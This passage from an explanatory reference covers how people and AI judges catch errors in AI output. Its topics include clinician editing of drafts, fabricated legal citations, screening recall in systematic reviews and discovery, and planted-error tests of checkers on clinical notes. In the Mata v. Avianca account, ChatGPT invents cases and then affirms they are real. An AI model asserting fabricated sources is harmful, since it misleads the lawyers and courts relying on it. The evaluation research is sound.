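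The drafts in these trials came from GPT-4-era models. Newer models may need less editing, but how much less is hard to predict because an accurate draft may still not be what the doctor wants to say. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Text the clinician would have to delete lowered a draft's precision, and text the clinician would have to add lowered its recall. Three small models that a hospital could run itself averaged 7% precision and 26% recall. Training them on 144,000 past conversations raised precision to 15% but lowered recall to 16%, so doctors would have less to delete and more to add.

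Most of what a doctor deletes under this measure isn't false but may be repetitive, too long or not in that doctor's style, so 7% precision doesn't mean that 93% of the draft was fabricated. The team also didn't time anyone editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, told Dartmouth that editing three quarters of a message may take longer than writing it, and guessed that drafts would help substantially once doctors had to change less than 30%.

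These small time savings matter for safety because the easiest way to save time on a draft is to skip checking it. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of AI drafts answering hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. A clinic that measures only how fast its doctors reply can't tell whether they are fast because the drafts are good or because they aren't checking them carefully.

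### Citations in court filings

Lawyers can check for some errors more easily than doctors can. Software can look up every citation in a brief, but a lawyer has to open the case to check a quotation and read the decision to check that it supports the argument. Finding a missed controlling authority, a decision the court must follow, takes the most work because, as Williams argues, it means redoing the research.

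Williams cites a New York judge who called missed authorities a major problem with AI-generated filings. The filings omitted controlling decisions of the state's appeals court. A brief can have this flaw even if every case it cites is real and accurately quoted.

The opposing side provides some protection against omissions in a brief, because it has a strong incentive to raise any missing precedent that hurts the brief's argument. But it is unlikely to mention one that would have helped, so the client may lose without anyone learning why.

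Invented citations, by contrast, leave evidence. The AI Hallucination database had logged more than 2,293 incidents when Williams consulted it in 2026. That number counts only the fabrications that somebody noticed, and calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that used AI. AI use has grown quickly, so the database could keep growing even if the tools became more reliable. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

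The best-known incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research the answer and cited several decisions that it had made up. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them and told the court. The judge ordered copies of the decisions, and Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

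Schwartz and his colleague, Peter LoDuca, had several chances to catch the error before that. Schwartz looked for one of the decisions in a legal database and didn't find it, but it didn't occur to him that the case might be invented. He asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. LoDuca read the filing for style and signed it without opening any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz. Avianca's lawyers were the first reviewers who had a reason to doubt the citations, and they found the problem by looking them up.

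The fabrications were easy to check for, but they got through because the lawyers didn't think such an error was possible. By 2026, after years of publicity and sanctions, that excuse had become less credible. New York's model rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, requires anyone who files AI-assisted work to "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases. It also requires careful review in general, but gives no comparably concrete instruction for finding omissions.

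### When checking pays

Fabrications still reach the courts, and one plausible reason is that checking takes time and usually finds nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, sets out a model of how much a sensible worker would check. A draft has probability q of containing an error. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

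1 − e^(−V/κ)

A worker who finds the error spends R minutes repairing it. An error that gets through costs somebody c minutes later on, where c is larger than R. The expected time from receiving the draft onwards is therefore

V + q × R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + q × c × e^(−V/κ)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. Even the first minute doesn't meet that condition unless q is above

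q† = κ / (c − R)

Above this threshold, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†)

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error counts as ten hours lost and the threshold is 0.85%. The worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, but for less than a minute if only 1% do.

In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the worker stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking. In the model, a better AI system therefore makes the work faster but doesn't make the final product more accurate until its error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each claim to its source, does improve accuracy. The exact results depend on the formula for finding errors, and they shift somewhat if the worker stops at the first error found.

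Under the model, a careful lawyer might have good reason to check every citation but never look for missing authorities. Suppose that letting either error through loses 3,000 more minutes than repairing it in time, and that finding an invented citation takes 3 minutes while finding a missed authority takes 300. Checking for invented citations is then worthwhile if more than 0.1% of drafts contain one, but looking for missed authorities is worthwhile only if more than 10% of drafts omit one. By this calculation, a lawyer whose tool misses a controlling authority in 8% of briefs would be right not to look for any of them, though the clients might disagree.

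The model includes everyone's losses, but a reviewer may consider only their own. If the worker in Lijo's example bears a tenth of the 600 minutes, that worker's own threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%. Sanctions on lawyers bring the two thresholds closer together for fabrications, but have less effect for omissions that no one discovers.

Workers also decide how long to check a draft based on the error rate they believe, which may be wrong. Someone who is told that 1% of drafts contain errors when 10% do will check each one for less than a minute instead of 12, and errors will remain in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the later consequences of the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate when the rate is uncertain.

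By this reckoning, the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues gave little weight to errors. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty and the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty ones, so about 15% of all drafts went out with an error. Letting that many through would be the best policy only if a missed error did as much harm as losing about seven times the time it takes to find one. Presumably the doctors either expected far fewer errors or cared less because no real patient would receive the replies.

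Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment on AI reviewers, not people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs written by another, each with nine figures from company filings. The drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs, so all the errors were planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine figures saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

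When the stated error rate was accurate, the reviewer usually checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. At 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards checked every figure in all of them. The formula wrongly predicts a gradual increase in checking.

The prediction about misplaced trust held up. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were faulty when 30% were. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so the errors that got through were ones it hadn't checked. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

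A model that follows prices written into its instructions is a poor stand-in for a tired doctor, and Lijo says the result doesn't carry over directly to people. The paper's closest evidence about people is a reanalysis of an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They finished each task 11.5 minutes sooner but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check an exercise with no client. The published data can't separate the two explanations.

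The American Bar Association's guidance, which Williams discusses, allows lawyers to verify a tool's work less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on it. Lijo's rule for how much testing is enough is roughly 3/q† audited drafts in a row without an error, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold q†. A firm would need about 3,000 clean filings for invented citations, where the threshold is 0.1%, and about 30 for missed authorities, where it is 10%. To check for missed authorities, though, the firm would have to research each of those 30 filings again from scratch.

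## Screening documents for systematic reviews and legal discovery

Omissions are easier to measure when an AI system only sorts a fixed collection, because someone can go back and read part of what it discarded. In such tasks people normally read only what the system keeps, so they will probably never notice an omission, which here is a wrongly discarded document. Rejecting a wrongly kept document takes them a few minutes.

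### From search results to included studies

A *systematic review* collects all the studies on a question and combines their findings, often to guide medical treatment. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, give the numbers at each stage of a review about what people's gaze communicates:

1. The team searched four databases and removed duplicates, which left 5,291 records.
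2. The lead researcher discarded 4,160 records whose titles clearly ruled them out.
3. Screeners read the titles and abstracts of the other 1,131, and the team selected 922 for full reading.
4. The team obtained 859 of the full texts and judged 316 studies eligible.

Most AI screening tools work at step 3. A paper must typically meet every written inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion, so one misjudged criterion can discard a relevant paper. If the abstract doesn't give enough information to decide, screeners usually keep the record because the full text will settle the question. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an average of 89 seconds per record for a human screener. At that speed, one person needs about 250 hours to screen 10,000 records, and the usual standard is for two people to screen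 independently.

### How many relevant records the models keep

Published results for AI screening range from excellent to poor. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* evaluates otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 for screening. The source for the model is the developers' page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Figalová and colleagues tested newer models on their 1,131 records, and Huotala and colleagues ran nine models on records from 24 software-engineering reviews.

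| Model | Records | Relevant records kept | What the model discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 in otto-SR | 32,357 | 96.7% | 97.9% of irrelevant records |
| GPT-5.4, two runs (Figalová and colleagues) | 1,131 | 82–83% | 55–58% of all records |
| Gemini 3.1 (Figalová and colleagues) | 1,131 | 83.9% | 43% of all records |
| GPT-4.1 (Huotala and colleagues) | 34,528 | 63% | 86% of irrelevant records, 80% of all |
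| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Huotala and colleagues) | 34,528 | 47% | 93% of irrelevant records, 88% of all |

GPT-4.1 had a recall of 97% in one study and 63% in another, so the difference must come from the instructions, the subject matter or the definition of a relevant record. For otto-SR, a record was relevant if the original review still included it after reviewers read the full text. Huotala and colleagues used the original reviews' screening decisions, which were based partly on details that abstracts rarely mention, such as the year of publication.

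The share of relevant records a model appears to miss can depend heavily on how "relevant" is defined. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a regularly updated review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. The model kept every study that the review finally included, but only 58–100% of the records that people had kept after reading the abstracts. It would have reduced the screening work by 65–85%. If only the final list matters, omitting the other records is mostly harmless.

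In the software-engineering data, results depended more on the review than on the model. The models lost 49% of relevant papers in the average review, but the loss ranged from 18% to 85%, so a tool's average recall is a poor predictor of its recall in the next review. On a 5% sample of the records, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, barely improved on seven older ones. The newer models' decisions had an average correlation of 0.365 with the correct ones, compared with 0.347 for the older models.

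People also miss relevant records. In the otto-SR study, graduate-level researchers kept 81.7% of them. In the gaze review, the lead researcher and a team of four assistants each kept 82–83%, about the same as GPT-5.4, and selected a similar number of records for full reading.

Such omissions can change medical conclusions. The developers of otto-SR used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews on health care. They found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64, although the updating may explain part of the gap. After two people checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost one. Processing the 146,276 records took two days, compared with an estimated 12 work-years by traditional methods, according to Cao's conference abstract of the same title (2026). Garrison (2026)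 reached a less hopeful conclusion from other Cochrane reviews, because GPT-5 ranked some of the included studies so low that people would still have had to read every abstract.

Repeating a run can also change which studies pass screening. Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records in the gaze review, and 29 eligible studies passed in only one of the runs. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83% to 87%, but would have left more full texts to read.

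Changing the prompt can shift the operating point much further. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts. Those with the best balance of precision and recall kept 72.2% of relevant records and rejected 66.1% of irrelevant ones, which would save more than 8 of the roughly 13 weeks that screening takes in a typical review. The prompts with the highest recall kept 98.8% of relevant records but rejected only 8.7% of irrelevant ones, which would save little more than a week.

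### What evidence-synthesis bodies advise

Cochrane and three similar organizations allow AI in their reviews if reviewers can show that it won't compromise the work, according to their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025). They also require human oversight and full reporting. They suggest using AI as a second screener for rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone and has an estimated 13% risk of excluding a relevant study.

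The statement builds on the RAISE recommendations, and new RAISE guidance came out in March 2026. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that, under the new guidance, reviewers who use an AI tool for screening should validate it within their own review. That is sensible given how much recall varied between the software-engineering reviews. In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, Flemyng (2026) sums up the current advice on all language-model tools as "proceed with mitigations" and says the field has not agreed on what performance is good enough.

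Cochrane has set thresholds for its trial of two commercial tools, which it chose from 48 submissions. It will drop a tool if the tool's screening recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. This rule removes bad tools, but passing it doesn't show that a tool is good. A tool that found 17 of 20 relevant records would pass, because its recall would be 85%, with an interval from about 62% to 97%. Validation within a single review often has to rely on numbers this small. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each, so one missed study could lower recall by up to five percentage points.

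### Estimating recall from the discards

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a model screens them with 95% recall and 90% specificity. It keeps 95 relevant records and 990 irrelevant ones, so people have 1,085 to read. At 89 seconds each, that takes 27 hours instead of 247. The other 8,915 records include the 5 relevant ones that the model missed.

The reviewers don't know that there are five. To estimate the number, they can read a random sample of the discards and scale up:

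estimated missed = (relevant records in sample / sample size) × number of discards

estimated recall = relevant kept / (relevant kept + estimated missed)

A sample of 500 would contain 500 × 5/8,915 = 0.28 relevant records on average. In practice it contains a whole number of them, almost always none or one:

| Relevant records in the sample | Chance | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
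| 0 | 75% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 22% | 18 | 84% |
| 2 | 3% | 36 | 73% |

None of these estimates is close to the true recall of 95%. The most likely result, a sample with no relevant records, is also weak evidence. Even if the discards held 52 relevant records, a sample of 500 would miss all of them about one time in twenty, so the reviewers could be 95% confident only that recall was at least about 65%.

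To show with the same confidence that recall was at least 90%, they would have to read about 2,100 discarded records without finding a relevant one. That would take 52 hours, twice as long as reading everything the model kept. The check would also probably fail, because a sample that large would contain at least one of the five missed records about three times in four.

Comparing two searches takes less work. If they are independent, the total number of relevant records is roughly the product of the two searches' counts divided by the number of relevant records both found. For the two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review, this gives about 276 eligible studies, but the team had already confirmed 316. The estimate is too low because two runs of one model, like two similar code scanners, tend to miss the same things.

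### Technology-assisted review in lawsuits

Sampling works better in legal discovery, where collections are larger and usually contain many more relevant documents. In *discovery*, each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Lawyers often use *technology-assisted review*, which typically works like this:

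1. Lawyers label a batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. Software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking, and the software learns from their new labels.
4. When relevant documents become rare, the lawyers stop and read a random sample of the rest. This is called an *elusion test*.
5. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, or an important one, they continue the search.

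Suppose a collection of a million documents has 100,000 relevant ones, and the review keeps 200,000, including 80,000 of the relevant ones. Recall is 80%, and 2.5% of the 800,000 discards are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discards would contain about 38 relevant documents, enough to place recall between roughly 75% and 85%. The collection is 100 times as large as in the screening example, but the sample is only three times as large. The estimate's margin of error depends mainly on how many relevant documents the sample contains.

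The elusion rate, the share of discarded records that are relevant, can be low even when recall is poor. If the model in the screening example had missed 50 of the 100 relevant records, its elusion rate would still have been below 1%. Anyone who receives an elusion rate should therefore also ask for the estimated recall.

Courts generally expect a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and the two sides often negotiate the method. But the side that runs the search may benefit if the search misses a damaging email, and the other side normally can't read the discarded documents. Reviewers who know they are reading a sample of discards may also expect to find nothing and overlook relevant documents, so it helps to mix in some documents that the system kept.

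### Weighting recall with F-beta

Evaluators who want one score for a screening tool often use the F-measure. Its general form lets them give recall more weight than precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. A larger β favours recall, and people usually describe β as how many times more important recall is. The formula is easier to interpret when written with counts:

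F_β = (1 + β²) × kept / ((1 + β²) × kept + β² × missed + false)

Here "kept" is the number of relevant documents in the output, "missed" is the number of relevant documents left out, and "false" is the number of irrelevant documents in the output. A missed document counts β² times as much as a wrongly included one, or four times as much in F2. β² corresponds to C_O / C_F in the inclusion rule.

*Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation* (Míguez-Rego, 2026) argues for F2 when a person will check whatever the model keeps. The paper's best model sorted 300 uses of a Galician word by meaning, with 100% recall and an F2 of 0.944. Together these figures imply a precision of about 77%, which can't be calculated from F2 alone. The model in the screening example removes 89% of the reading and loses 5% of the relevant records, but its F1 is only 0.16 and its F2 is 0.32.

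Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, suggests setting β to 1 divided by the base rate, because someone searching by hand has to examine that many items on average to find a relevant one. In the screening example, β is then 100 and the model scores 0.95. But a useless tool that keeps all 10,000 records would score 0.99, because the formula squares β and so counts each omission as much as 10,000 wrongly kept records. Berry suspects that squaring β gives recall too much weight and proposes using plain β. The model then ranks above the useless tool, 0.87 to 0.51.

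### When low precision is acceptable

Berry's broader argument is that developers worry too much about low precision. It applies to critical tasks that people would otherwise do by hand, by searching the whole collection. The output should then be compared with that collection, and the share that people have to read is

share to read = base rate × recall / precision

Suppose 10% of a collection of 10,000 items are relevant. A tool with 100% recall and 50% precision leaves 2,000 items to read, while a tool with 90% recall and 70% precision leaves about 1,286. The second tool has the higher F1 score, but Berry would choose the first. Its users would read about 714 more items and find 100 more relevant ones, which seems worthwhile if omissions are serious.

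Berry adds that rejecting a false candidate is often faster than finding a true one. For example, a tool that looks for links between a program's requirements and its design can show both texts side by side, whereas a person working by hand has to find them first. Abstract screening benefits little from this, since a kept abstract takes about as long to read as any other, so almost all the time saved comes from having fewer abstracts to read. The argument is weakest for reports like those curl receives, where rejecting a false one can take hours.

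Under Berry's formula, the minimum acceptable precision falls when fewer items are relevant. If people are willing to read 20% of a collection and the tool has perfect recall, they can accept precision as low as 50% when 10% of items are relevant, and as low as 5% when 1% are. These minimums are correct if someone would otherwise read everything. If nobody would, the acceptable precision depends on whether each additional relevant item is worth the additional reading.

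The comparison of 515 prompts shows how much reading it can take to find the last relevant records. In a collection of 10,000 records with 100 relevant ones, switching from the balanced prompts to those with the highest recall would add about 27 relevant records and 5,700 irrelevant ones. Each extra relevant record would take more than five hours of reading to find. Only 0.47% of the added records would be relevant, compared with 0.42% of all the records the balanced prompts discard, so reviewers would do almost as well by reading 5,700 of those discards at random.

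Very large outputs are a problem even when the percentages look tolerable. Berry checks the formula on a software project called CM-1, which has 51,700 possible links between requirements and design elements, 361 of them real. One search method found 97.1% of the real links with a precision of 1.5%, but it returned about 22,100 candidates, which would take nearly 370 hours to check at a minute each. Berry advises asking the readers beforehand what share of the collection they would accept, and a limit of 20% would rule this method out. But 20% of a million emails is 200,000, so a limit in hours would be safer. Berry also assumes a generous schedule, which lawyers in discovery may not have.

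The argument also depends on readers staying alert. Berry acknowledges that checking nearly always loses some true items but assumes that the loss is small. If a reader recognizes 98% of the relevant items in the more precise tool's output but only 88% in the longer output, both tools end up with recall of about 88%, so the extra reading gains nothing.

Human screeners can easily lose more relevant records than the model does. In the screening example, the model kept 95 relevant records and missed 5. If a lone screener wrongly rejects 13% of relevant records, as the joint position statement estimates, about 12 of those 95 will be lost. A second person who read the same 1,085 records independently would recover about 11 of the 12 with another 27 hours' work, whereas a model with perfect recall would have saved only 5.

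## AI checkers and tests with planted errors

A second human reader can catch much of what the first one misses, but takes just as many hours. A second AI model, called an *AI judge*, can read the source and the output and flag problems. It costs cents, and Fox and colleagues describe it as the standard check on AI-written clinical notes. It can replace a human filter only if it catches enough errors of each kind without too many false alarms, which researchers measure by planting errors.

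### How a planted-error test works

The tester starts with a verified text, changes it in one known way, and gives the checker each version separately. For example, the tester could take a correct summary of the roof meeting and make one copy that omits the notice period and another that gives a false budget of £14,000. Because the tester knows what is wrong with each copy, omissions are as easy to count as fabrications.

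A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate on correct texts, because a checker that flagged every summary would catch every planted error and still be useless. Testers can also compare the scores a checker gives to the correct and flawed versions of a text. *Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice a checker never has the correct version for comparison, so a high figure shows only that it responds to the error at all.

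*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used planted deletions to show that language models are bad at noticing missing text. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. The same three models scored between 29% and 74% at finding missing lines in those kinds of text.

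Their explanation is that a model attends to pieces of text, and a gap gives it nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. Placeholders aren't a remedy, though, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

Those models are now old. Wizwand's leaderboard *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a May 2026 entry that scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on code changes. The entry pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model, with a pipeline that apparently writes code to make the comparison. Ordinary software can compare two versions of a file line by line, so a model that can run programs doesn't need to spot the gaps itself. Judging a summary is harder, because a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose.

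### AI judges on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on that harder task in August 2026. They first considered using published clinician notes as the correct versions, but an AI audit found that all 98 had at least one material discrepancy with their transcripts. Instead, they had models extract a list of facts from each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then removed, added or changed one fact at a time, which gave 500 pairs of notes.

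Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes, which made them hard to remove completely. Of the attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 44% failed a later check. The team therefore included some pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

The main comparison used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 complete notes. Eight judge designs, all running on one GPT model, covered every combination of three choices:

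- whether to check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers

The judges' paired discrimination was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions. They barely did better than guessing when a fact was missing, even with a complete version for comparison.

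The simplest design gave one yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supported the note. It flagged 84.0% of notes with added or altered content, 9.6% of notes with an omission, and 8.9% of complete notes. The first two rates are close to the 90% and 10% assumed in the worked example at the start of this reference. Doctors who reviewed drafted messages caught both kinds of error about equally often, so the assumption fits this AI judge much better than it fits the doctors.

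If an omission does five times as much harm as a fabrication, the inclusive draft B has a loss of 5.5 with this judge's catch rates, and the cautious draft A has a loss of 10.4. The comparison is rough because the judge flags a whole note, so somebody still has to find and correct the error. Each test note also had only one planted error, whereas draft B has 13 fabrications.

### Why rewording and voting did little

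The simplest judge had no instruction to look for omissions, and it flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of complete notes. Adding an instruction to check completeness raised those rates to 40.3% and 31.8%. The instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, without making it much better at telling them apart.

Asking eight times and voting on the answers changed those two rates only to 42.3% and 32.1%. Voting cancels out random variation between answers, but it can't supply information that none of them contain. An automated search for better prompts did no better. Its most promising prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new notes.

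One change in wording did help. Fox and colleagues took their company's production prompt, deleted its statement that omissions aren't errors, and added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions. The added instruction raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, so the judge still flagged about one complete note in eight, which is a nuisance.

Asking "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look up. The remedy that worked best was to ask many narrower questions instead, such as "Does the summary give the tenants' notice period?"

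### Turning "what is missing?" into a list of checks

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works like this:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model drops facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades the rest by severity.
3. A checker reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
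4. A model takes a second look at the absent facts, and must quote the note to show that one is there after all.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The automated prompt search had also produced a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the test allowed no reasoning before the answer, so the judge could not write the list. It worked once the team allowed reasoning.

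| Checker | Paired, omissions | Paired, added or altered | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions | 0.639 | 0.754 | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the pipeline's advantage. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact gave 0.786.

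How the pipeline combines the verdicts also matters. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average, so complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts.

The pipeline checks only whether the listed facts are in the note, so an invented fact doesn't lower the score. This is the opposite of an ordinary judge's weakness, and the pipeline's users need a separate check for fabrications. The single prompt avoids this problem by comparing the texts in both directions.

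Both methods do badly when the note restates the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt flagged four. Less information is lost in these cases, but the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look.

The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note and the single prompt about $0.05, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which a doctor can check in seconds. The single prompt's flag is just a score below 10, so the doctor may have to reread the whole note.

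If 15.4% of notes had an omission, as in the scribe census, that would be 154 of every thousand notes. At the benchmark's rates, the pipeline would flag about 38 of them along with 23 complete notes, and the single prompt would flag 57 along with 52 complete notes, so both would miss most of the notes with omissions. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions, although on a different task.

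### More reasoning, another model and real notes

The eight designs ran without reasoning before answering, to keep them cheap and fast, so their poor results don't show everything a current model can do. With a high reasoning setting, a plain prompt that asked about completeness improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions, matching the list-and-check prompt. The team didn't test whether the plain prompt would then also flag single notes reliably, so some of the list-and-check prompt's benefit may come from reasoning. Reasoning can't explain the whole benefit of lists, because the version of the pipeline that scored 0.786 used none when checking the facts.

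More reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so it didn't narrow the gap between the two kinds of error. For one prompt, more reasoning made almost no difference.

The team also ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paired discrimination was 0.95–0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55–0.68 for omissions, so the gap isn't limited to one company's models. But with a plain prompt, Gemini flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of complete notes, whereas the GPT model flagged 4.7% and 5.7%. On notes where both designs had a 2.1% false-alarm rate, the pipeline raised Gemini's detection rate only from 16.5% to 22.1%. The list may therefore help a better judge less. Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from that of its reasoning.

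The largest problem appeared when the team applied its methods to 261 notes from the scribe census, using the cut-offs from the benchmark.

| Checker | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

False alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single prompt. Real notes leave out more than the benchmark's repaired ones, so the pipeline found two absent facts per note instead of one. Some of these "false alarms" are probably correct, since the census's strict reviewers rejected many plausible omissions. The true rates are therefore lower than those in the table, by an unknown amount.

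Lowering the single prompt's cut-off from 10 to 8 reduced its false-alarm rate to 5.2%, with a detection rate of 32.2%. The team didn't adjust the pipeline in the same way. The single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set the cut-off using a fair number of its own notes. If 5 of 100 complete notes raised an alarm, the true rate could still be from about 2% to 11%.

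The pipeline usually flagged real notes for the right reason. In about three quarters of the flagged notes with a verified omission, it identified the fact that the census had found missing. In a blinded comparison, a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten cases where it disagreed with the best simple judge. However, that physician was the lead author, and Fox and colleagues work for Composo, the company behind the census.

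### Judging an answer and listing all of them

A list of checks helps only if it is nearly complete, and models are often poor at writing complete lists. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version of the task, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it had to list every word that satisfied the rule. A program determined the correct answers, so none were open to dispute.

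| Model | Judging (F1) | Listing (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A model that lists the words in one go has to choose each entry and decide when to stop without examining the candidates one by one. Reasoning lets it apply the rule to each word first, which closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude. Asking for the rule as a short program also worked. Three Qwen models that listed the words badly wrote programs that selected them almost perfectly (F1 of at least 0.98). If a rule defines the set, anyone who needs all of it is therefore better off asking the model for the rule and letting a computer apply it.

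Software tests have to accept every correct program and reject every wrong one, and whoever writes them must often work out the right behaviour from a description. Qwen models were fairly good at judging whether a given program was correct (F1 of 0.74–0.90). The tests they wrote rejected about 94–98% of wrong programs but accepted only 19–42% of correct ones, mostly because the models had miscalculated what the program should return. Reasoning cut the gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but gave no improvement for GPT-5.1.

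A simple safeguard is to run the tests on a program known to be correct, just as one can give an AI judge a complete note. Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that failed this check. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, but only 20–39% of Qwen's sets remained. Many of the discarded sets could be repaired. For one model, replacing each wrong expected value with the known program's output raised the usable share from 21% to 69%. However, both the check and the repair require a correct program, and writing one may be the whole task.

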